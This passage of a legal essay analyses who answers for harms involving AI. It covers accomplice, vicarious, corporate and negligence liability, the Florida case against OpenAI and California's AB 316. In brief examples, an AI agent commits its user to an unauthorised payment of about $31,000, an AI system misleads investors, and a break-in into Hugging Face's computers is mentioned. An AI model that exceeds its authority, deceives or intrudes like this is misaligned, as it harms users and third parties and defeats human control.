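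Florida had not announced criminal charges against OpenAI by early December 2026. Ikner's trial will not begin until 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*. Prosecutors could charge an accomplice before convicting Ikner, but they would have to prove that the crime took place.

Uthmeier's comparison of ChatGPT with a person leaves out the hardest part of the case, which is proving a guilty mind. A person who answered Ikner's questions, knowing what he planned and wanting to help, would be an accomplice, but ChatGPT cannot be one. Nothing made public so far shows that anyone at OpenAI read the conversation before the shooting. Prosecutors would need to prove that someone at OpenAI had a guilty mind, or establish one for the company as a whole. Uthmeier seems to recognise this, since he has said his office is examining what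 executives designed and intended, and how much they knew.

In a Canadian case, OpenAI's staff knew more. In February 2026 an 18-year-old woman killed eight people in British Columbia, and the authorities say she had planned the attack with ChatGPT for months. OpenAI had closed her account months earlier for breaking its rules. Its human reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning", so they did not tell the police, and she opened a second account. A charge of helping her would still be weak, because closing the account withdrew help and failing to call the police is generally not a crime.

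Uthmeier wants to change the law so that prosecutors do not face this problem. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that his proposal would apply to any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that participates in a crime. Penalties would include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in Florida. Florida's next regular legislative session begins in March 2027. If the final bill did not require intent, AI companies would lack the main protection that FedEx had.

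Other prosecutors have asked for voluntary changes. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 state and local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on 3 December 2026. They asked that chatbots refuse to explain how to modify firearms illegally or buy them without a background check. They also asked for human review of high-risk conversations and a "crisis protocol" for users who mention guns and show violent or suicidal intent. They want the protocol to stay on even if a user calls the conversation role play. The letters could be useful evidence in a case based on recklessness or carelessness, but they do not make the companies accomplices to future shootings, just as official warnings were not enough to convict FedEx.

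Uthmeier also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. In September he asked the court to halt OpenAI's development work (Rohrer 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In a separate federal lawsuit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the Florida State shooting. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anybody (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

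### When victims sue the supplier as an accomplice

Civil law has its own version of accomplice liability. Many American courts follow section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law of civil wrongs. It makes a person liable for harm caused by someone else in any of these situations:

- The two of them acted together or followed a common design.
- The person knew that the other's conduct was a breach of duty and gave substantial assistance or encouragement.
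- The person gave substantial assistance in producing the harm and, in doing so, breached a duty of their own to the victim.

The second situation requires knowledge but not a wish for the harm, so a supplier can be liable to the victim without being guilty of the crime. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar, Bernard Welch, and kept the accounts for his sales of stolen goods. Welch killed a man during a burglary. Hamilton had not known about the killing, but the court held her liable for the death because she had knowingly helped a criminal business in which violence was foreseeable.

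The Supreme Court has since made this kind of claim difficult to win against large suppliers. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute. The companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and their software recommended the group's posts to users. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the law required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The recommendation software treated the group's posts like any other content, and the companies had no general duty to remove terrorists from their platforms.

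In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico alleged that American gun manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers for the drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse, but an exception can apply if they aided and abetted illegal sales. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico's allegations did not meet this exception. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers assisted, and failing to impose stricter controls on dealers was not active help. Nor was making models that were popular with cartels, since many lawful buyers also wanted them. AI companies have no equivalent statutory protection, so a victim can also sue them for carelessly making a crime easier.

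The latest of these decisions, *Cox v. Sony* (2026), is about copyright. Cox, an internet provider with millions of subscribers, received more than 160,000 notices of suspected piracy by its customers. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records that Cox issued warnings and suspended some accounts, which the music companies considered inadequate. The Supreme Court held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that the copyright owner must prove that the provider actively induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court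 Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), argued that courts should leave other forms of secondary liability available.

All three decisions concern federal law, so state courts can apply section 876 more broadly to claims under state law. But most judges will probably find the Supreme Court's reasoning persuasive, because it draws on the same common-law principles.

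In the English case *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), record companies sued the maker of a twin-deck tape recorder that made it easy to copy music. The House of Lords held that Amstrad was not liable, because it had enabled buyers to copy but had not authorised them to, and had not joined in a common design with them.

### Section 876 and AI agents

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses section 876 differently. Yao argues that a user and an AI agent often work together much as two people do, with one setting the goal and the other choosing the steps, but does not claim that the agent is itself a wrongdoer. Courts already have rules for sharing responsibility between people who act together, and Yao argues that they can adapt these rules by asking what the user authorised and where the agent departed from it. The main evidence would be the interaction log.

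One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had authorised it to approach people but not to commit him to such a payment, and the log would show when it exceeded that authority.

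This seems a practical way to divide responsibility between a user and a developer when neither intended the harm. It is less useful when the user is a criminal, because Section 876 already applies directly to the criminal and the supplier, who are both legal persons. The difficulty in that case is proving what the supplier knew, and a detailed log does not prove it if no employee ever read the log.

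### How the factors apply to three products

The developer of a general-purpose AI model is in much the same position as FedEx. In example B, the agent may give the thief very specific help, such as finding the stranger's login details and making the transfer. But the developer is not an accomplice, because its staff did not choose to help that user, most customers use the model lawfully, and the business does not depend on theft. This would change if an employee learned that a customer was running a fraud ring and switched off the model's refusals to let the customer continue. A seller who advertises an AI model on hacking forums as a tool for crime, as the seller of WormGPT did in 2023, is also much closer to Backpage.

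English law also makes it a crime, under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A developer would find it hard to deny believing that a few of its users might try. However, the Crown Prosecution Service advises prosecutors to consider whether the program is widely sold through legitimate channels and has substantial lawful uses, so a charge against a mainstream AI company is unlikely.

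A voice-cloning service that never checks whether the speaker has consented is a harder case. The service is more closely connected to impersonation, but it has lawful uses, such as making audiobooks or restoring the voice of someone who has lost theirs. Leaving out a check is a failure to act, and *Smith & Wesson* suggests that this is not enough to make the company in example C an accomplice. Prosecutors would look for more active conduct, such as staff coaching customers to pass a bank's voice checks, or the company charging extra to remove the marker that identifies a recording as artificial.

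The website iSpoof, whose founder was prosecuted in England, was such a business. For a fee, it let callers display a false phone number, so that fraudsters could appear to be calling from a bank. Its founder, Tejay Fletcher, pleaded guilty to charges that included supplying articles for use in fraud, and was sentenced in 2023 to 13 years and four months in prison. Under section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits that offence by supplying a program knowing that it is designed or adapted for fraud, or intending someone to use it for fraud. The seller of an ordinary voice program in example C has neither that knowledge nor that intention.

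When a seller removes a robot's safety limits, its liability depends largely on why it did so. Suppose the security robot in example A normally cannot grip hard enough to break a bone. If the manufacturer ships every unit without that limit to make the robot better at lifting, it may be careless or its product may be defective, but it has not set out to help anyone commit an assault. If it removes the limit for one customer who says he wants to hurt a colleague, it has given specific help with a crime it knows about. In England the manufacturer would be an accomplice to the assault even if it cared only about the sale. An American jury could infer from the same facts that the manufacturer meant the assault to succeed, particularly if the manufacturer charged extra.

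A customer is more likely to give a vague reason or none. A seller who only suspects that the customer will commit a crime does not know it, and suspicion alone is not enough for accomplice liability in either country. In the US, deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, so a seller who tells a customer not to explain why he wants a robot that can break bones runs a serious risk of liability.

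## When an organisation answers for what its machine does

A supplier that knows nothing of its customer's plans is seldom liable for the customer's crime. Employers have less protection, because vicarious liability makes them pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and trained those employees carefully. Companies now give robots and AI agents work that employees used to do, but vicarious liability does not cover harm that the machines cause.

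### Liability for an employee's wrong

In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), a UK Supreme Court case about a rape by a religious elder, Lord Burrows described vicarious liability as unusual because it makes a defendant who committed no tort liable alongside the person who did. A court asks first whether the wrongdoer was the defendant's employee, or in a position much like an employee's. It then asks whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the wrongdoer had authority to do that it can fairly count as part of the job.

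Independent contractors normally fall outside the rule. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Barclays Bank was not vicariously liable for sexual assaults that a doctor had allegedly committed during medical examinations of job applicants. The bank had arranged the examinations, but the doctor ran his own practice. On the same day the court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an internal auditor who had put his colleagues' payroll data online, because although he was an employee, he was pursuing a vendetta against the company.

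According to Lord Burrows, the core idea is that an organisation that benefits from a person's work should also bear the risk of wrongs the person commits while doing it. American courts apply a similar rule, *respondeat superior*, and ask whether the employee was acting within the scope of employment.

The security firm in example A may therefore have to pay for the visitor's broken arm if its guard ordered the attack. Controlling the robot and dealing with visitors were his job. In *Mohamud v Morrison* (2016), the same supermarket chain was liable when its petrol station attendant attacked a customer who had made a simple enquiry. The visitor's case is weaker if the quarrel was private and had nothing to do with the building. Many American states would then reject the claim, because they require the employee to have acted at least partly to serve the employer.

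### Why nobody is vicariously liable for a robot

An organisation can be vicariously liable only for a tort committed by another person. A robot has no legal personality, so it cannot commit a tort. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the July 2026 legal statement on AI harms reaches the same conclusion for all AI. The statement does not bind any court, but Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) expects it to influence judges.

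Suppose a supermarket uses a robot to clean its floors during opening hours. The robot turns into an aisle and knocks over a customer, who breaks her hip. If an inattentive employee had done the same with a ride-on cleaning machine, the supermarket would be vicariously liable. Because a robot did it, the customer has to identify a person who was careless.

A supermarket employee might have taped over a sensor because the robot kept stopping, or sent the robot out again after it had started to swerve. The supermarket would then be vicariously liable for the employee's carelessness. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that the legal analysis is the same as for any other wrong by a member of staff. But if the staff used the robot properly, the customer cannot rely on vicarious liability. She would have to show that the supermarket itself was careless, or sue the manufacturer.

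### Duties that an organisation cannot hand over

An organisation may also owe a non-delegable duty, which means it can hire someone else to do the work but remains liable if that person does it carelessly. The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The court held that the education authority would be liable if the contractor's staff had been careless, because the lesson was part of the teaching the school had undertaken to provide.

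Lord Sumption identified five features of such cases:

- The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
- The defendant already has the claimant in its custody or care, and so has a positive duty to protect them.
- The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
- The defendant has delegated part of the duty to a third party, along with some control over the claimant.
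- The third party was careless in performing that very task.

He treated an older group of cases, about exceptionally hazardous work and dangers on the highway, as a separate category.

The legal statement applies this idea to a National Health Service trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare the trust has taken responsibility for providing. According to Mishcon de Reya, the holder of such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. The trust can then seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises hospitals to secure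 indemnities in their contracts as well.

This conclusion is persuasive when the developer was careless, but less certain when the AI was wrong and nobody was careless, because *Woodland* concerns a duty to see that care is taken, not a guarantee of success. A judge might compare the AI's report with the one a competent radiologist would have written, but that would mean judging software by a standard the law sets for people.

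A hospital might also argue that it had merely bought a tool. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a chip from a badly made metal tool flew into a worker's eye. The House of Lords held that the employer was not liable for the manufacturer's carelessness, because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier. The patient's best answer is that the AI carries out part of the diagnosis, whereas the toolmaker did none of the employer's work.

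The supermarket customer would probably fail Lord Sumption's test at the start, because she is an ordinary adult who can leave whenever she likes and the supermarket has not taken her into its care. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note in *New tech old law part 2* (2026) that non-delegable duties are rare.

An employee stacking shelves in the same aisle would be better protected. Employers have a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work. Parliament also reversed the result in *Davie* through the Employers' Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, which makes an employer liable when its equipment injures an employee because of a defect that was a third party's fault. If the manufacturer had been careless, the employee could therefore recover from the supermarket, but the customer could not.

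In the US the customer would have a better chance. Many states treat a shop's duty to keep its premises reasonably safe for the public as non-delegable. In those states the supermarket would be liable if its contractor had serviced the robot carelessly, but she would still have to prove the carelessness.

### The case for treating a robot like an employee

In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) argues that the people who control an AI system should be strictly liable for the harm it does, by analogy with an employer. Lior calls the AI a "judgment-proof" agent, meaning that a victim cannot collect money from it. The person in control can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the machine, whereas a victim can do little to guard against it because its behaviour is hard to predict.

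Lior finds problems with each of the other analogies popular with scholars. A claimant who treats the AI as a product must prove a defect, which is difficult if nobody can explain what the system did or show that a different design would have been safer. Victims who can prove a defect could still add a product liability claim. The law on animals also imposes strict liability, but it depends on whether an animal is wild or domesticated, or whether its owner knew it was dangerous. Lior considers the first distinction arbitrary for AI, and thinks a "vicious propensity" would be hard to identify in software. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also argues that existing doctrines, including *respondeat superior*, can attribute an AI system's conduct to human principals.

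On Lior's approach, the supermarket would pay for the customer's broken hip without any search for a careless employee. This fits Lord Burrows's reason for vicarious liability, since the supermarket benefits from the robot's work. It would also be odd for the customer to lose a claim because the supermarket replaced a cleaner with a machine.

But Lior's rule goes further than the analogy supports. An employer is liable only for an employee's torts, not for every injury the employee causes. If a healthy cleaner faints without warning and the cleaning machine rolls into a customer, no one has committed a tort and the supermarket owes nothing. Under Lior's rule, the supermarket would have to pay if a robot failed just as unexpectedly. That may be good policy, but it is a new form of strict liability rather than an extension of vicarious liability to robots.

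Under a closer analogy, the supermarket would be liable only if a careful human cleaner would have avoided the customer. The customer would then have about the same protection as before the robot arrived. English judges would still have to drop the requirement that another person committed a tort, which the Supreme Court restated in 2023, so Parliament is more likely to make this change.

The "employer" can also be hard to identify. A supermarket may lease its robot from a company that updates the software and can take control remotely. Lior would hold those in control liable, which here could mean both the supermarket and the leasing company.

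### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent must be loyal to the principal, who can sue if the agent is not. Software cannot agree to anything or owe loyalty, so the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

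Even if software could be an agent, its user would not automatically be liable for injuries it caused. A homeowner who hires an estate agent is not normally liable if the agent runs somebody over on the way to a viewing, because the agent is an independent contractor. Liability for physical harm caused by someone else usually arises from employment, which gives the employer control over the worker.

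The best-known American case on AI and agency, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns a company acting as an agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, and Workday replied that it was not the employer.

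Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of Mobley v. Workday to continue because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of their job, deciding which applicants to reject. She distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet or an email program. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claim but not the claims that the software disproportionately affected protected groups, which do not require a discriminatory motive. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over.

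Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated. The alleged agent was Workday, a legal person, and the judge did not hold that its software was an agent. The 2024 ruling exposed Workday itself to liability as the alleged agent, whereas vicarious liability makes the principal liable. The case is therefore more useful against vendors that make decisions for their customers than against a supermarket whose robot hits somebody.

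### California's ban on blaming the AI

A narrower California statute, AB 316, was passed in 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. It stops civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, a defence much like the one Air Canada tried in *Moffatt*. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, cited cases in which AI had drawn children into self-harm or suicide, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

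The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs affecting physical or virtual environments. A chatbot and a cleaning robot that learns its routes would probably both qualify.

The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* leaves every other defence available. In California, the supermarket could not defend itself by saying that the robot had chosen to turn into the aisle. It could still argue that:

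- the customer had slipped and broken her hip before the robot reached her
- no reasonable supermarket could have foreseen that the robot would turn there
- the manufacturer was at fault for a bad sensor
- the customer had stepped in front of the robot without looking.

The statute also doesn't create new liability. The customer must still establish a ground for her claim, such as negligence, and the supermarket can still argue that it was careful.

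A defendant may try to recast the forbidden argument as one about foreseeability, claiming that nobody could have predicted what such an independent system would do. The statute seems to allow this, but the jury would then have to consider what the defendant should have known about the system, rather than treat its autonomy as a complete defence. The ban may therefore change fewer verdicts than its wording suggests.

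AB 316 could matter more when a jury divides the blame. Under California law, each defendant pays only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. If a jury could assign 60% of the fault to the robot, the customer would lose 60% of that compensation, because the robot cannot pay. AB 316 appears to prevent this. It still lets defendants present evidence about the comparative fault of any other "person or entity", but that phrase hardly describes a robot, and blaming the robot would come very close to the defence the statute forbids.

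### When a company is guilty of a crime

AB 316 does not apply to criminal cases. A company can commit a crime, but it has no mind of its own, so courts need a rule for attributing a human's guilty mind to it.

Under American federal law, a company is now generally guilty if an employee, however junior, commits an offence within the scope of employment and at least partly to benefit the company. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909) for extending *respondeat superior* to crime. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction after its managers paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. A company can be guilty even if the employee disobeyed instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the company was guilty because a hotel's purchasing agent had threatened a supplier with the loss of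 its business, although company policy and his manager's instructions forbade it. The *Model Penal Code* is narrower for most serious crimes, since it makes a company's guilt depend on the conduct of its board or senior managers.

Under the identification doctrine, English law traditionally treated a person's guilt as the company's only if that person was its "directing mind and will". In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a shop charged a customer full price for washing powder it had advertised at a reduced price, because the manager had failed to check the stock. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was not Tesco's directing mind, so his failure was not the company's. The doctrine made large companies much harder to convict than small ones.

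Parliament has since widened the rule twice. From December 2023, an organisation could be guilty of an economic crime committed by a senior manager. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to all offences. According to Reed Smith, section 250, in force since 29 June 2026, makes the organisation guilty if a senior manager commits an offence within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds that whether someone is a senior manager depends on their function, not their title. The term covers people who play a significant role in decisions about how a substantial part of the organisation's activities is run, or who actually manage that part.

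The guard in example A is not a senior manager, so in England the security firm is not guilty of his crime. In a US court that applied the federal rule, the result would depend on his motive. He arguably acted for the firm's benefit if he broke the visitor's arm to clear the lobby for the night, but he did not if he was settling a private quarrel. An English firm would face a serious risk of conviction if its operations director had told guards to have the robot hurt people who refused to leave.

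### When no employee had a guilty mind

All of these rules transfer guilt from a human to a company, so they fail if no human is guilty. That may be so in the Law Commission's example of the AI system that misled investors. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that basing liability on intention might shield the use of AI from liability for this reason, and they favour objective standards of conduct instead.

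Mukherjee and Chang suggest examining the system for evidence. They would treat its pursuit of a goal as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight and its safeguards as a proxy for a standard of care, and then trace these to human choices. This could help prosecutors find an employee who rewarded the system for sales and removed its checks on truthfulness. Without such an employee, evidence from the system should not be enough for a conviction, because a machine's pursuit of a goal does not prove that any person intended the result.

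Some American courts combine what different employees knew to decide what a company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the required reports. The appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them. But combining employees' knowledge does not establish an intention that no employee had. Combining what OpenAI's teams knew before the Hugging Face break-in might help show that the company was aware of a risk, but would not prove that it intended to access Hugging Face's computers.

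English courts refused to combine the fault of several people in this way after the 1997 Southall train crash, which killed seven passengers. Parliament later passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. An organisation is guilty under this Act if the way it managed its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care, and if senior management played a substantial part in the breach. The organisation can be guilty even if no individual is. The Act could apply if the robot in example A killed the visitor, but not if it only broke the visitor's arm.

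For lesser injuries, English prosecutors can use the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Act makes it a crime for employers to fail to protect the public, so far as is reasonably practicable, from risks created by their work. The prosecution does not have to prove a guilty mind, or even that the risk injured anyone. Once the prosecution shows that there was a risk, the employer must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. In the version of example A in which an outsider hacked the robot, the security firm would find this hard to prove, because nobody had changed the factory password.

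The newer offence of failing to prevent fraud looks similar but still depends on a human offender. Under this offence, in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Senior managers do not need to have known about the fraud. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million.

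An AI agent cannot be the associated person, so the company whose system made false statements to investors would be safe from this charge as long as no human was dishonest. If a junior salesperson discovered the false statements and kept the system running to win more business, that salesperson might well be guilty of fraud. A large company would then have to prove that its procedures were reasonable, and it would help if they had included checking the system's statements to investors.

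## Negligence, and criminals who exploit someone else's carelessness

Nobody is vicariously liable for a machine, so a person injured by one usually has to prove that a human or company was careless. The fullest account of how English courts might approach such a claim is the legal statement on AI harms of July 2026. Six barristers, Lavy and colleagues, wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. It does not bind any court, but Whittaker, who advised the barristers, notes that courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statement on cryptoassets. The new statement does not cover deliberate harm, data protection or the use of AI by public authorities.

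The drafters conclude that English law needs no special regime for AI. Businesses in a supply chain will mostly use contracts to settle who pays for what. Negligence matters most to people who have no contract with anyone responsible, such as the visitor in example A.

### Who owes a duty of care

AI hardly changes a user's duty. In the drafters' example, a radiologist owes a patient the same duty whether the radiologist reads the scan by eye or uses software to read it. A deployer that puts a robot among the public is in a similar position, because the deployer can easily foresee that a badly run robot might hurt someone.

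Developers are further from the victim. According to A&O Shearman, the maker of a program that reads medical scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the program was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose AI system on which other companies build products, is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee. A Californian case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, may show how far this limit protects developers in the US. According to Mandagere, the claimants allege that ChatGPT encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts, while OpenAI answers that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times.

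The drafters also suggest that a developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has sent out updates to fix dangers. A&O Shearman points out that this could discourage developers from issuing such updates, but expects the fear of being found negligent to outweigh that. The firm is probably right, because a victim can establish much of a negligence case by showing that the developer knew of a dangerous fault and did nothing.

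Negligence is less useful to people who lose only money. English law generally imposes no duty to avoid causing pure economic loss (financial loss that does not follow from injury or property damage) unless the defendant took on responsibility for it. In the version of example B where the user asked only for a higher balance, it was arguably careless to give an AI agent that goal and a bank login, but the stranger would still do better to seek a refund from the bank or sue for unjust enrichment.

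### What counts as careless when the machine decides

Only people and companies owe duties, so a judge can ask whether a driver should have braked earlier but not whether a robot behaved reasonably. The more autonomous the device, the more the case depends on what humans did beforehand. Mandagere lists what a court would examine, including how the defendant tested the AI, whether they took reasonable steps to choose a suitable model, and whether they should have used AI at all. If the system learned its behaviour from data, as many now do, its programmers did not write the rule that caused the harm, so the court looks instead at the data they gave it and the results they checked. The claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found that kind of failure hard to predict.

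Poor supervision can also be negligent. A deployer that lets a new robot patrol alone on its first night has to justify that choice, and a user who sees an AI agent making errors and lets it continue may be careless even if the original instruction was sensible.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the statement's drafters consider it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Freshfields places this sentence in the discussion of causation, where the issue is whether the AI's own decision breaks the link between a careless company and the victim. The drafters compare the AI to a child, whose deliberate act does not usually excuse a careless adult. A claimant must therefore still prove the carelessness, which strict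 liability would not require. The family in the Law Commission's example, whose infant was injured by a thoroughly tested household robot, would probably still lose.

### Weighing the cost of a precaution

A person can take reasonable care without taking every possible precaution. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away, and Judge Learned Hand expressed the owner's duty as a formula. A person who omits a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Since few precautions remove a risk completely, it makes more sense to compare the burden of a precaution with how much it reduces the expected harm.

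Suppose a security firm can protect a robot's remote access by changing the factory password, and can also require a code from the guard's phone. Suppose also that the average injury from a hijacked robot costs $100,000 (an invented figure).

| Protection | Cost per year | Yearly chance of injury by a hijacker | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory password | $0 | 1 in 200 | $500 |
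| New password | $5 | 1 in 500 | $200 |
| New password and phone code | $305 | 1 in 2,000 | $50 |

Changing the password costs $5 and prevents $300 of expected harm, so the firm is careless if it doesn't change it. Adding the phone code costs another $300 but prevents only another $150 of expected harm, so on these numbers the firm may leave it out. If somebody posted instructions online for hijacking this model and the chance of an attack rose tenfold, the code would prevent $1,500 of expected harm a year, and the firm would be careless to leave it out.

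These numbers are usually unknown, and the probability of a crime is especially hard to estimate because criminals adapt to whatever protection they find. The formula also treats a dollar saved by the firm as equal to a dollar lost by the visitor, although the visitor gains nothing from the saving and cannot refuse the risk. English judges weigh similar factors without calculating, and sometimes reject the trade-off. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground, and the club was not liable because such hits were rare. Lord Reid added that if the risk had been substantial, the difficulty of preventing it would have been no excuse.

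### When a criminal comes in between

A careless defendant may escape liability if the harm resulted from someone else's crime, because courts are reluctant to hold one person liable for another's free choice to commit a crime. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), young people broke into an empty cinema and started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable. The owner had not known of earlier attempts to start fires there, and people have no general duty to stop strangers from committing crimes.

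The result is different if the crime is what the defendant should have guarded against. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the door unlocked when he went out for wallpaper, and a thief took the owner's jewellery. The decorator had to pay because he had agreed to look after the house, and theft was the danger of leaving it open. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* contains the same rule for the US. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable for an assault on a tenant in a shared hallway because crime in the building had been rising while the landlord let its security decline.

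The English statement compares AI developers to the maker of a knife, who knows that some buyers will stab people but is not liable when they do. According to Freshfields, the statement predicts the same result for most AI developers, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be for the developer to be liable. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because one AI model can enable far more harm than one knife. It cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), where the Court of Appeal allowed a claim to proceed against a company that had sold a ship for scrap, knowing it would probably end up in a dangerous Bangladeshi breaking yard.

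### Giving a device to the wrong person

A supplier is in a much weaker position if it knew, or had reason to know, that the person who did the harm was likely to use the thing dangerously. American courts call supplying a thing to such a person negligent entrustment. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother had begged a Missouri gun shop not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. Two days later the shop sold the daughter one, and she killed her father with it. The state's Supreme Court let the mother sue for negligent entrustment.

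England reaches similar results through ordinary negligence. In *Attorney General of the British Virgin Islands v Hartwell* (2004), an officer left his post, took a police revolver to a bar and shot at his former partner, injuring a tourist. The Privy Council held the government liable for giving an unsuitable man access to a gun, but not vicariously liable, because the officer was on a private errand. The visitor in example A could use this argument if the guard ordered the attack over a private quarrel. Even if the security firm was not vicariously liable, it might have to pay for putting a man it knew to be violent in charge of a robot.

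Whether negligent entrustment covers AI services is less clear. The *Restatement* describes the supply of a physical thing, which fits a rented robot better than an online account. But a company that keeps an account open after learning that its user is planning an attack has made much the same mistake as the gun shop. A claimant could instead sue for ordinary negligence.

### The stolen Kias and Hyundais

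Recent American cases have tested whether a carmaker can be liable for harm done by people who steal its cars, though it normally knows nothing about them. According to the allegations of cities that sued, as set out in the Ninth Circuit's *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor Am. Inc* (2025), Hyundai and Kia made 25 models between 2011 and 2022 without engine immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without the right key. Most other makers had fitted them for years. In late 2020 teenagers known as the "Kia Boyz" posted videos showing how to break in, remove a plastic cover and start the engine with a USB connector, often in under a minute. Thefts soared, and some of the thieves hit pedestrians or committed other crimes.

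Seventeen cities and towns sued the carmakers over the resulting costs. The trial judge let the negligence claims proceed, reasoning much as Hand had that the harm outweighed the "relatively slight" burden of fitting anti-theft devices. The carmakers objected that they had no duty to control thieves. They cited *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which New York's highest court held that gun makers owed shooting victims no duty over how they marketed and distributed their guns, because there were so many possible claimants and the connection was so remote. Business groups supported the carmakers, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2024) argued that foreseeing a crime is not enough to create a duty to prevent it. The cities replied that they were asking the carmakers only to design cars properly before any thief was involved, not to control thieves.

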